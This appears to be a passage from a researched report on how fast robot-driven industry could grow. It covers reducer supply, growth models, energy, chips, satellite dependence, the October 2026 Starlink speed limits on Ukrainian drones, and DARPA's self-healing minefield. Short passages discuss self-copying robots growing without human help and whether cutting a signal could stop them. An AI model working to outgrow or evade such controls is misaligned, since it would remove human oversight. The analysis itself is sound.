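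The supply of reducers, the precision gearboxes in robots' joints, would limit robot production first. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers, a common type, each year. A humanoid needs about six, so that would be enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. Denain and Rivière expect this limit to rise, because reducers need far less precision than chips and no clean rooms. They think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. Dexterous hands would add many more reducers, possibly tripling the number in each robot.

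New factories also take time to build. In China, a robot factory could start production 6 to 9 months after construction begins if money were unlimited. Most Western countries need two years or more, although converting a car plant takes only 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 workers. These factories only assemble the robots, so the worker count excludes the people who make the parts.

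Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become useful enough at the end of 2027 to set off enormous demand. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. They also consider 100 to 200 million drones a year achievable, because the war in Ukraine has shown that manufacturers can expand production before they have large factories.

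Raising output from 16,000 humanoids a year to between 5 and 10 million by the end of 2030 would require doubling it every seven or eight months. A fully automated economy is forecast to double more slowly, once a year. A small industry can grow this fast because it draws machine tools, metal and workers from a much larger economy. Once robot-making made up a large share of that economy, it could grow only as fast as its suppliers.

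### A growth model with two industries

John von Neumann, who designed the self-copying machine, also worked out how fast an economy can grow if it makes everything it needs. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) explains that each industry in his model turns fixed amounts of some goods into fixed amounts of others. The problem is to find the mix of industries that lets the output of every good exceed its input by the largest factor.

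Two invented industries illustrate the method. A machine in the metalworks makes 4 tonnes of metal a year, and a machine in the workshop uses 4 tonnes a year to build two new machines. Either industry can use the new machines, and 30% of all machines wear out each year.

Suppose there are 100 machines, half in the metalworks and half in the workshop. The metalworks makes 200 tonnes of metal a year, exactly enough for the workshop to build 100 machines. Thirty of these replace machines that wear out, and the other 70 add to the total, so the economy grows at a rate of 0.7 a year and doubles in about a year.

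Any other mix is slower. With 25 machines in the metalworks and 75 in the workshop, there is only enough metal for 50 new machines a year, and doubling takes three and a half years. With 10 in the metalworks, the workshop can build only 20 machines a year while 30 wear out, so the economy shrinks despite having plenty of workshop machines.

A calculation for a real economy uses one equation for each good:

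output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out equipment + growth rate × amount in use as equipment

For machines in the balanced example, the equation is 100 = 0 + 30 + 0.7 × 100. A computer searches for the fastest-growing mix of industries that satisfies all the equations.

### Binder's estimate for a whole economy

Binder applied this method to US government tables that record what 402 industries buy from one another, and to data on their buildings and equipment. The latest detailed tables cover 2017. He assumed that robots and data centres replaced all human labour while production methods stayed the same, and found that output could double roughly every year.

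The technical version is a series called *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Its first part starts by assuming free labour, then adds factors that slow growth one at a time. The figures below assume that factories run around the clock, as in wartime, except during maintenance.

| Costs and delays included | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
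| Plus doubled mining and fossil-fuel costs | 0.70 | 1.0 year |
| Plus construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Plus consumption by people | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The doubling time depends mainly on how quickly the economy can reproduce its buildings and heavy machinery, and depends little on the robots themselves. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot works around the clock and replaces labour worth $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robot manufacturing accounts for only 1.4% of output, compared with 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row would rise only from 0.9 years to 1.5.

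Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because extra factories would have no workers. It also has the wrong mix of industries for fast growth, as in the example with too few machines in the metalworks. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long correcting that mix would take. Machinery and metal production could double within months, but electricity and other utilities would need about four years for their first doubling and roughly two for the next. The number of robots would reach tens of millions within the first few years.

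These are upper limits for 2017 methods, and they assume a planner who always invests in the right industries, but better methods would raise them. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models an economy without offices and other things that only human workers need, with cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and with some older methods that used more labour and less machinery. These changes reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months, though Binder considers several of them uncertain.

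The result doesn't depend much on which country's data is used. Less detailed tables for 18 industrial countries give an average doubling time of 1.3 years, excluding two countries with unreliable data. Germany's is the longest, at 1.8 years. But the model leaves out trade between countries, and all of them import machines and parts they might find hard to make.

The same method is of little use for estimating how fast a small group of robots could multiply. A thousand robots with a workshop but no steelworks or chip plant would have almost none of the industries in the tables, so the supply of imported parts would limit their growth.

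### Forethought's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, divides the growth into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through a phone camera and giving advice. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better-performing workers, better-run firms and office staff moving into manual work could together raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, robots replace the human workers, and factories can build more factories without human labor. In the third, very small machines build things far faster than large ones can.

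For the second stage, they estimate a doubling time of about a year, using two rough methods. One compares the value US manufacturing adds in a year with the value of its buildings and equipment. The first is about half the second, so reproducing the buildings and equipment would take about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less.

The other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. A robot that works day and night at twice the pace of an average labourer would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a share of the robot factory's cost, which is spread over perhaps ten years. If the number of factories has to double every year, each has to pay for itself about ten times as fast. After corrections for this and for cheaper AI labour,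 this method also gives about a year.

The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting the first method, and all the estimates rest on similar data about what equipment costs and produces. Davidson and Hadshar also call their work a rough note and say they have limited confidence in it.

Their later stages are much more speculative. They expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, based on how costs have fallen in other industries. Suppose it takes three, starting from a doubling time of one year. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on. An unlimited number of doublings would then fit into six years, which is impossible, so physical limits would have to slow growth at some point.

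Davidson and Hadshar put that limit at a doubling time of days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that complex things can physically be copied that fast. But rats eat food that other organisms have already made, while a robot economy has to make its own steel and chips. Davidson and Hadshar also say that individual robots probably won't be able to copy themselves, and that a large set of factories and machines would do so together.

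### What if some tasks still need people?

Binder replies to this objection by arguing that people freed from other tasks could do the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran short of workers. He expects that AI would have learned the last tasks by then.

The fifth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* looks at what those tasks might be. In the industries that a self-copying economy needs, only about a third of the work requires movement and skilled hands. Half of this manual work is in factories, where engineers can arrange things to suit robots. Another 32% is outdoors, and the other 18% is in maintenance and repair, which Binder considers particularly difficult to automate. Manual maintenance and repair is therefore about 6% of all the work. If people had to keep doing all of that 6%, production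 could grow about 17-fold.

In a model by the economists Jones and Tonetti, the tasks that machines can't do limit total output, however good machines become at everything else. They calculate that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened, even with machines improving as they did.

This doesn't contradict Binder, since his 20-fold limit also comes from a few tasks holding back the rest. The disagreement is over whether AI would learn those tasks before growth reached the limit. Past automation took decades, but it happened without AI that could do research and engineering. Binder's reply also assumes that the freed workers could be retrained, but an office worker can't become a skilled repairer of chip-making equipment in a week.

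More importantly, the reply holds only while people cooperate. A robot population without human help would have no freed workers to do the tasks it couldn't. If it couldn't do one in 20 of the essential tasks, it would stop growing when its stocks ran out, and would not reach 20 times its original size.

*Toward deep automation* argues that the hardest tasks to automate are often the least important, because they come up rarely and outside the regular flow of work. Rare tasks do add little to labour costs, but some, such as difficult repairs, can still be essential.

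### Delays in construction

A factory adds nothing to growth while it is under construction. The third part of Binder's series shows the effect with a simple model. If an economy could grow at a rate *a* without delays, and everything it builds takes *T* years to come into use, its actual growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *a* × e^(−*gT*)

If *a* is 0.7 and machines don't wear out, the economy doubles in a year without delays. A one-year delay reduces *g* to 0.45 and lengthens the doubling time to about 18 months. If the machines were ten times as productive, the economy could double in five weeks without delays, but it would still need five and a half months with the one-year delay.

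Delays therefore matter much more for forecasts of doublings in weeks than for Binder's yearly doubling. In his full model, the doubling time is 18 months even with delays of two years for buildings and six months for equipment. He considers average delays of two or three months realistic for buildings once robots work around the clock, because much of the material arrives late in construction. This looks optimistic for the first factories, because nobody would yet have experience with robot builders. Denain and Rivière note that the United States took four years to build a synthetic-rubber industry from almost nothing in the Second World War, even with ample government money and priority.

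### Energy and minerals

Energy is a stronger objection, because a growing economy needs more power stations before it can run more factories, and power stations take a lot of equipment to build. Binder's estimate also starts from an economy that burns fossil fuels. He calculates that a fourfold expansion would largely exhaust the world's oil reserves, and that burning enough coal to replace the oil would be disastrous for the climate.

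The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares how long different industries take to produce enough to replace their own equipment, including everything their suppliers need. Machine-tool makers take about a month. Solar power plants take 1.6 years, the longest of any industry listed. An economy running on them would take at least about 17 months to double. The first part gives a similar figure for solar power with four hours of battery storage. Binder agrees with a reader that four hours is not enough for a reliable supply, so the real time would probably be longer.

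Binder also describes a very light solar system, with panels meant to last only a year, that could generate as much energy in about ten days as it took to make. This might let the energy supply double in weeks, but it depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Binder says that robots, vehicles and chips might then limit growth.

Minerals matter less at first. Mining is only about 1% of output, so it could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Copper is the most worrying of the common metals. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of it, nearly all still in use, so doubling the world's equipment would take about as much again. Ore now contains around 0.5% copper. In an economy ten times today's size, miners would be using ore with about 0.15%, and below 0.1% the energy needed to extract copper rises at least a hundredfold.

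Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring and in motors, though the motors would be about a third larger. Dysprosium, a rare metal that keeps strong magnets working at high temperatures, would be harder to do without. Ferrite magnets need no rare metals but store only about a tenth as much energy. Shortages of these metals would probably make robots worse or bulkier, but they wouldn't prevent the first few doublings.

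### The speed of chip production

Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that chip production might be the bottleneck, because it is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips account for only a small part of the equipment an economy needs, and that investors could make up for long delays by expanding the industry more. He also said that he hadn't studied chips in detail and that the problem could be hidden inside a larger industry in his data.

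This is probably the weakest point in his calculation. His tables list purchases for about 400 industries, but his figures for the equipment each one needs cover only about 70 broader groups, so he presumably uses the average for all electronics for a chip plant. A small share of spending can also hide a bottleneck, just as high closure by mass can. If only one company can make an essential projector for advanced chips, extra money can't double the supply until that company and its suppliers expand. A commenter pointed out that production of simpler chips would be easier to scale up, which would help with motor controllers but less with the AI that runs the factories.

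### Could governments stop it?

Binder thinks regulation would slow growth but probably couldn't stop it. If one country banned the robots, others could allow them and become far richer and better armed, so every country would have a reason to allow them. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) is more cautious. It reviews nine arguments against explosive growth and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive, but it lists physical bottlenecks and the strength of regulation among the main open questions. It concludes that explosive growth is plausible but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

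Binder is right that a ban in one country would not be enough, but he assumes that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, which is not yet true. Starting one would require advanced chips, the machines that make them and millions of reducers, and only a few countries supply these. Those countries could delay everyone else for years by refusing to export them, but would find it much harder to refrain from building an automated economy themselves.

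## What can a robot get from satellites, and who can cut it off?

A few countries and companies also control the satellites that robots use. Satellites can give a robot its position, images of the ground around it, and a connection to distant people and computers. A jammer can drown out navigation signals over a wide area, a supplier can refuse to deliver images, and the operator of a data network can block one account, one region or every terminal moving above a set speed. In October 2026, such a speed limit disconnected Ukrainian drones in flight. The best evidence suggests that the order came from inside the White House, but nobody has accepted responsibility.

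### Position, images and data

A navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver calculates where it is from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. The United States, the European Union, Russia and China each run a worldwide system (GPS, Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou), and most new receivers can use several of them. Because the link is one-way, a receiver needs no account, and the satellites can serve any number of robots.

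A basic satellite navigation receiver is accurate to about five metres under an open sky. That is enough for a delivery drone to find a garden, but a tractor would drive over the crops. Farmers put a second receiver at a known spot, where it measures the error in the signals and radios corrections to the tractor. This reduces the error to two or three centimetres, and many robot lawnmowers use the same method. It still isn't accurate enough for a robot hand to plug in a connector. The signals also barely reach indoors, where most factory robots work.

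To get a satellite image to a robot, somebody orders it from a provider, a satellite takes it while passing over, and the provider processes the data and delivers the file, usually hours later. The robot can learn from the image which bridge has collapsed, but not where a person is standing now. Some farm machines already spread fertiliser according to maps made from satellite images. The files are a manageable size. An image of an area 10 kilometres square, with one pixel for every 30 centimetres and one byte per pixel, takes up about 1.1 gigabytes.

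To send and receive data by satellite, a robot needs a terminal and an account. The largest network is Starlink, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceX and has thousands of satellites in low orbits. Ukraine's Hornet drones carry the smallest Starlink terminal, the Mini, and the tractor maker John Deere offers Starlink for farm machines outside mobile phone coverage. Ocean robots that need only short messages often use Iridium, an older network whose smallest modules weigh about as much as two sheets of paper.

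| Service | What the robot gets | Delay | Power | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic navigation | Position to about 5 m | Several new positions a second | Under 0.1 W | Chip and antenna, tens of grams |
| Navigation with corrections | Position to 2–3 cm | Several new positions a second | About 1 W | Small circuit board, better antenna and radio |
| Images | Details of 30 cm to 10 m | Hours to days | None of its own | A data link |
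| Iridium messages | Up to 340 bytes each | Seconds to a minute | Under 1 W on average | 11 g module and antenna |
| Starlink Mini | 100 megabits a second or more | 25–60 milliseconds | 25–40 W | 1.1 kg panel, 30 by 26 cm |

A humanoid could carry the Starlink terminal without much trouble. Figure's current robot has a battery of about 2.3 kilowatt-hours, which lasts about five hours, so it draws roughly 460 watts. A 30-watt terminal would shorten its working time by nearly 20 minutes. Robots in a building could instead share one rooftop terminal over Wi-Fi, but then blocking a single account would disconnect them all.

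### What can the link carry?

Suppose a robot needs a 10-gigabyte set of designs and software to build a copy of itself. That is 80,000 megabits, so at 100 megabits a second

download time = 80,000 ÷ 100 = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes. A slower Iridium connection of 88 kilobits a second would take ten and a half days, which is still short compared with the time needed to build a factory. The robot also needs the file only once, and can then pass it to its copies directly. Information is therefore not what limits copying.

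Teleoperation is more demanding, because the robot has to send video and Starlink's uploads are much slower than its downloads. If each robot sends 5 megabits of video a second and the terminal can upload 20, people can steer only four robots at a time through it. The link could therefore be too slow for people to run a whole factory remotely, even if it can deliver the factory's designs in an afternoon.

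Delay is a separate limit. A signal from the robot goes up to the satellite and down to a ground station, and the reply makes the same trip in reverse, so

least delay = 4 × height of the satellite ÷ speed of light

The minimum round-trip delay through a satellite 550 kilometres up is about 7 milliseconds. For geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator at 35,786 kilometres, it is about 480 milliseconds. Starlink's real delay is several times the minimum because the data also has to queue and travel through the ground network.

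A robot's balance, grip and collision avoidance have to run on board because satellite links can drop out. A two-legged robot that waited ten seconds for balance instructions would fall over. Even without dropouts, the link adds a delay. If a cup slips from the robot's hand, it falls 8 millimetres in 40 milliseconds, a typical Starlink delay, so a distant computer on a good low-orbit link could almost catch it. A delay of 480 milliseconds would let the cup fall 1.1 metres, probably to the floor. A distant computer can still choose the robot's next task, since a pause of a few seconds rarely matters there.

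### Jamming, withheld images and blocked accounts

Navigation signals are easy to jam because they are extremely weak when they reach the ground. The satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, and a receiver picks up roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watts. A jammer of a few watts on the same frequency can drown out the signal for kilometres around. Using several satellite systems protects a robot if one government switches its satellites off, but it helps less against a jammer, because GPS, Galileo and BeiDou share a main civilian frequency.

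False signals can do more harm than jamming because the robot doesn't detect that anything is wrong. In 2013, researchers from the University of Texas used them to turn a 65-metre yacht off course while its instruments showed it sailing straight ahead. Armed forces use encrypted signals to prevent this. Since 2025, Galileo has offered civilians a digital signature that lets receivers check where the navigation data came from, which exposes many false signals but doesn't prevent jamming.

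The owner of a navigation system can also make it less accurate for everyone. The United States deliberately limited civilian GPS to an accuracy of about 100 metres until May 2000. It couldn't do this to a single user, because GPS receivers don't send out a signal that identifies them.

A supplier of satellite images can refuse customers or cut them off. In March 2025, the US government suspended Ukraine's accounts on a commercial satellite image platform, then restored them within days. In October 2026, American officials threatened to stop giving Ukraine intelligence about Russian missile launches, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). That month, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained that allies had not warned of missile strikes on Kyiv. Washington reportedly blamed the weather, according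 to *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026) by the exiled Russian news outlet Meduza. A customer often can't tell a refusal from a technical failure. Old images remain useful where little has changed, so a robot with a stored map loses less from a cutoff than one that needs new pictures of a battlefield.

The operator of a data network has the most precise control over who gets cut off. A terminal has to identify itself before the network carries its data, and the network needs the terminal's location to aim a beam at it. The operator can therefore block an account or a region. It can also calculate terminals' speeds from their successive positions and disconnect those that move too fast.

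Such a network is harder for outsiders to jam than GPS, because the terminal's antenna receives signals mainly from the direction of the satellite it is tracking. But outsiders can also attack the terminals' software. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network. About 5,800 wind turbines in Germany lost remote monitoring but kept generating electricity, because their controllers could run them without a link.

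### Starlink limits before October 2026

SpaceX had already refused service to Ukrainian robots in certain areas. In 2022, Musk turned down a request to switch on coverage near Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack Russian warships with sea drones. In 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had also ordered coverage shut off over parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian offensive in autumn 2022. SpaceX disputed the report. The whole network also went down by accident in July 2025, when a software failure inside SpaceX cut off Ukrainian units and all other users for about two and a half hours.

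The speed limits began as a measure against Russia. In late 2025, a Russian drone unit called Rubikon used Starlink terminals to steer drones by live video into moving vehicles on the highway between Pokrovsk and Dnipro, Ukraine's main supply route in the western Donbas (Meduza, 2026). Ukraine asked SpaceX for help in late January 2026. It then moved to disable all unverified terminals, according to headlines from UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*.

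SpaceX also introduced a speed limit, a crude but effective way to pick out drones, since a soldier's terminal in a trench doesn't move. To keep Ukraine's own drones flying, its forces used special accounts on Starshield, the military version of Starlink that SpaceX developed for the US government. Kirill Lyukov, who heads the drone department of a Ukrainian charity, told the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi for *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) that ordinary terminals lost their connection at an average of just over 70 km/h, while the special accounts had no such limit.

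Ukraine also wanted to use Starlink over Russia. Zelensky said in August that his defence ministry had believed SpaceX was in favour and had asked him to get President Donald Trump's approval. The plan would have cost more than $1 billion. UNITED24 Media reports that Trump later told Zelensky that Musk had refused, and that Zelensky heard Musk considered it a major escalation. By the autumn, then, Ukraine's fast drones could use Starlink only where SpaceX allowed it, and only through accounts that someone in the United States could change.

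### What failed in October

Ukrainian units began losing connections without warning on the night of 13–14 October. According to Meduza, drones first lost their links above 160 km/h. The limit fell to 60–80 km/h the next day and rose again a day later.

Other reports date the lower limit earlier. NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026), published around midday on 14 October, reports that the activist Serhii Sternenko first described a limit of 160 km/h that morning, then problems at 60 to 70 km/h. Militarnyi found that connections dropped at speeds from 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the unit and the type of drone, and that the limit rose to 160 km/h on 15 October. The strictest phase therefore probably started on the first day and lasted about a day.

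Both speeds match limits that already applied to ordinary terminals. Lyukov put the limit for ordinary terminals at just over 70 km/h, while a source in the Ukrainian armed forces put it at 160 km/h for those on drones, according to Meduza. The simplest explanation is that the network started applying the ordinary limits to Ukraine's military accounts. That would have required a change to the list of exemptions but no new technology.

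Units of Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps told NV that their drones stayed in the air but lost the signal for 10 to 20 seconds at a time when flying at 110 to 120 km/h. At those speeds, a drone covers 300 to 670 metres before its pilot regains control. Pilots could keep the link by flying slower, but this made the drones easier to shoot down. Some strike drones have to go fast to take off, so they might not have been able to launch. One unit in the corps's area cancelled missions that same day.

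The limits also hurt defence and supply. Ukraine uses fast interceptor drones to ram or blow up Russia's Shahed attack drones, and even the slower, propeller-driven Shahed flies at around 180 km/h. *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (Ravid, 2026) adds that the restrictions hampered the drones that supply soldiers at the front. Russia launched nearly 4,000 strikes during the disruption, according to a letter from two US senators quoted in YAC News' *Senate Democrats demand Elon Musk preserve SpaceX records* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many of the strikes an unrestricted link would have stopped.

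The 160 km/h limit lasted until 24 October, when the defence ministry measured stable connections at more than 400 km/h, according to *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (Blann and Morton, 2026). Meduza's *Starlink service for Ukraine's military fully resumes* (2026) had prematurely reported a full return to normal, after a ministry source said on 15 October that Starshield was working again for users on the move.

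### Who ordered the limits?

Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House. They said Defense Department leaders had received a message that Ukraine's Starshield service had to slow down, but they didn't say who had sent it. A senior Ukrainian official said Washington had also told Kyiv it was a White House decision. The official American denial covered only the president: "No such request was ever made by the president." The White House didn't answer when Reuters asked whether somebody else there had made the request, according to The Straits Times.

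There was also a motive for the limits. Trump wanted Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, which he blamed for high energy prices ahead of the November elections, and his envoys had pressed for this at a tense meeting in Miami on 9 October. As Lyukov pointed out to Militarnyi, slowing drones over Ukraine would not have protected the refineries, because Starlink has never worked for Ukraine over Russian territory. The limits could therefore only have served to put pressure on Ukraine.

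Members of the administration contradicted one another. Trump denied making the decision and said Musk was not to blame either. Vice President JD Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth denied that the administration was involved (Blann and Morton list all four positions).

Musk's explanation changed too. On 15 October he wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield, so any limit is up to the military or the president. He blamed Washington for ten days, according to *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning* (Zoria, 2026). When the service returned, he said SpaceX had simply enforced its terms. *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026) reports that he accused Ukraine's military of using the civilian service for offensive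 strikes and said SpaceX had closed that "loophole" the week before. He described the permitted use as "civilian or defensive", but the published terms say that Starlink is not intended for defensive weapons either.

Musk's two statements are compatible if SpaceX limited ordinary Starlink and the government limited Starshield. But then the second statement doesn't explain why the military accounts failed. The two services are also hard to separate, because Starshield runs on Starlink's satellites and Ukraine uses Starlink terminals with Starshield accounts. Journalists disagree about which service the interceptors use. Ravid writes that Ukraine uses Starlink for its interceptors and Starshield for attacks, while YAC News reports that the interceptors carry Starshield terminals.

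Lyukov didn't rule out a software fault. A fault would explain why different units lost their links at different speeds, and why some terminals began to recover on the first evening. It doesn't explain as well why the limit then stayed at 160 km/h for more than a week. The most likely explanation for what happened in October is an order from somebody in the White House, perhaps badly carried out, but the evidence for that still comes from anonymous officials, and no document has become public.

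Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general for an investigation that might have settled the question. Senator Jack Reed's *Reed Helps Lead Bipartisan Push for DOD IG Investigation* (2026) argues that the cut also endangered American personnel in the region. The inspector general first suggested that the senators ask the Pentagon's policy office, which called the disruption a contractual matter for the Air Force and Space Force. He then declined to investigate, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026).

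### The limits return

The restoration lasted less than three weeks. On 12 November, Zelensky said Starshield had speed limits again, and Euronews' *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says* (2026) reported disrupted interceptions across the front line. The limit was 161 km/h (100 mph), almost the same as in October. Two Democratic senators, Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons, then told Musk to preserve all SpaceX records since 1 September that could show who gave the orders. They cannot force him to yet, but Democrats plan to open investigations when they take control of the Senate in January 2027.

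By 2 December the cause was still in dispute. In *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*, Vivdych (2026) reports that SpaceX gave Kyiv a technical explanation and that Musk says he restricted only Starlink. Vivdych also reports that the limit over occupied land still keeps interceptors from catching Russia's jet-powered Shaheds.

Rubio gave another explanation that day, saying Starshield was not operating in Ukraine because the contracts were not final (Militarnyi's *Rubio*, 2026). But Ukraine has had access to Starshield since 2024, and its current contract, which Germany pays for, reportedly runs until April 2027. A Ukrainian diplomat said in November that Kyiv urgently wanted talks on a new one (The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says*, 2026). Rubio may have meant this next contract, but that would not explain a speed limit under the current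 one. He also described Starshield as being under US control, which undercuts his earlier position that the limits were up to SpaceX and Musk.

The case shows that changing some accounts can be enough to disable robots that depend on a satellite link. Nobody damaged a drone, jammed a frequency or switched off a satellite. Senators and a foreign president have asked questions for weeks, but it is still not established who changed the accounts.

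### What can a robot do without satellites?

A robot that loses its link must rely on its onboard autonomy, which may be enough indoors. Warehouse robots navigate with cameras or lasers and a stored map, so they don't need satellite navigation. A factory robot that gets its instructions from a remote AI model would have more difficulty working without the link.

Running the AI on the robot avoids this but uses power. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer designed for humanoid robots, draws 40 to 130 watts, more than a Starlink Mini. In 2025, Google DeepMind released a version of its robot-control model that runs entirely on the robot. The largest language models still need data centres, so a robot that lost its link would probably keep its movement skills but get worse at planning and at diagnosing unfamiliar faults.

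Outdoors, a robot can estimate its position by measuring its own movement, for example by tracking how the ground shifts between camera images. The errors add up. If they amount to 1% of the distance travelled, the estimate is off by 10 metres after 1 kilometre and by 500 metres after 50 kilometres. The robot can correct its estimate by comparing camera images with a stored map. NASA's Perseverance rover did this in 2021 while landing on Mars, which has no navigation satellites. It matched pictures of the ground to a map made from orbit, worked out its position to within about 40 metres, and steered to a safe spot.

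Matching works well over towns and roads, but poorly over open water, fresh snow or fog. It also works poorly where the ground has changed since it was mapped, as it does under heavy shelling. A robot with good onboard navigation can therefore do without GPS much of the time, though not everywhere, and seldom with the centimetre accuracy a tractor gets from corrected signals.

Relays can replace some of the data link. Radio at the frequencies used for video travels roughly in a straight line, so the horizon limits its range. Over flat land,

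distance to the horizon in kilometres ≈ 3.6 × √(height in metres)

An antenna 1 metre above the ground has a horizon of 3.6 kilometres. A relay drone at 1,000 metres has a horizon of about 113 kilometres, enough to connect robots over a large area. But the drone has to stay in the air, and an enemy can jam it or shoot it down. Some Ukrainian units already have alternatives to Starlink, and a drone battalion told Militarnyi that some systems work without it.

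Another satellite network would be the closest replacement. Eutelsat OneWeb, a European competitor, already offers worldwide service from satellites 1,200 kilometres up, where the minimum delay is 16 milliseconds. Amazon and several Chinese operators are also building networks. A Starlink terminal can't switch to any of these, so a robot would need a second terminal and its owner would need a second paid account. Tucker and Lawrence (2026), in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*, report that Musk's limits have led armed forces to look for alternatives. A second network protects them if one company or government cuts off the first, but its operator could impose the same limits.

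Self-copying robots would need a satellite link less than Ukraine's drones do, because they could store the 10 gigabytes of designs on a memory card that weighs less than a gram. Cutting off their satellite service would stop the copying only if engineers had designed the robots not to hold the full instructions, as in the broadcast architecture, where the machines stop when an outside signal stops.

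## How do armed forces use these abilities and plan for them?

Armed forces have put most of their effort into onboard autonomy, because an enemy can jam a radio link and a supplier can cut off satellite service. They also make and repair drones close to the fighting, though people do nearly all of that work. In the 2000s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for a minefield that closed its own gaps and for parts of a robot that would burn plants as fuel, but neither entered service. No army appears to have a programme for robots that copy themselves.

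### DARPA's moving minefield

An anti-tank minefield stops working once the enemy clears a lane through it. Armies have often laid anti-personnel mines among the anti-tank mines to keep soldiers from clearing them by hand, but anti-personnel mines also kill civilians. According to *Self-healing minefield* (2004), DARPA wanted a minefield that worked without anti-personnel mines.

Each mine had a radio and could find its position relative to the others without GPS. When the mines detected a breach, each calculated a response, and some fired small rockets to hop into the cleared lane. The Register's *The self-healing, self-hopping landmine* reports hops of up to 30 metres, while *Mobile Minefield* (2003) describes mines moving hundreds of metres. Both could be right, because each mine carried eight rockets that it could fire separately, enough to travel about 240 metres in one direction.

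The project began in June 2000 and ended in April 2003 with a demonstration of 100 mines at Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri. Tom Altschuler, who had managed it, said the minefield "acts more like a fluid". If the enemy removed 20 of the 100 mines, the other 80 could spread out to close the gap without repairing or replacing any mine, but they would then stand further apart and have fewer rockets left.

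The Army then merged the project with two others to form the Intelligent Munitions System. Human Rights Watch's *Development and Production of New Landmines* reports that the three had cost $172 million by 2004, and that the Pentagon wanted $1.3 billion more by 2011. The system, later renamed Scorpion, became a set of anti-vehicle munitions that soldiers controlled from up to 1.5 kilometres away. The U.S. Army's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) doesn't mention hopping, and states that the Army was closing the programme "due to affordability".

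The Army's newer minelaying project is much less ambitious, because its mines stay where they land. The U.S. Army's *Warfighter milestone* describes a test in which soldiers remotely fired Autonomous Volcano, an upgrade of an existing machine that scatters mines. Firing it remotely keeps the crew out of danger.

### A robot that would eat plants

Robert Finkelstein's small company, Robotic Technology, proposed the Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot, or EATR, in 2003. It would find its own fuel so it could stay on a mission without resupply. Cameras and laser sensors would pick out plants, and an arm with a saw would cut them up and feed them into a furnace. The furnace would make steam to drive an engine, which would charge a battery.

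The energy figures are plausible. Finkelstein (2010) calculated in *EATR* that a vehicle that uses as much fuel as a military Humvee could travel 100 miles (160 kilometres) on 150 pounds (68 kilograms) of dry plants, or on 500 pounds of freshly cut plants, which hold more water. He estimated that a harvester could take in 150 pounds in about 15 minutes.

The hardware made much less progress. Biodiesel Magazine reports that in the first stage of the $850,000 project, Cyclone Power Technologies joined a steam generator to a small plant-burning furnace and made enough steam to run an engine. According to Scientific American's *Biomass-Fueled Robot to Chow Down On Veggies, Not People, Makers Insist*, the developers had yet to work out in July 2009 how the robot would recognise, chop and load plants. They also denied news reports that it would eat corpses.

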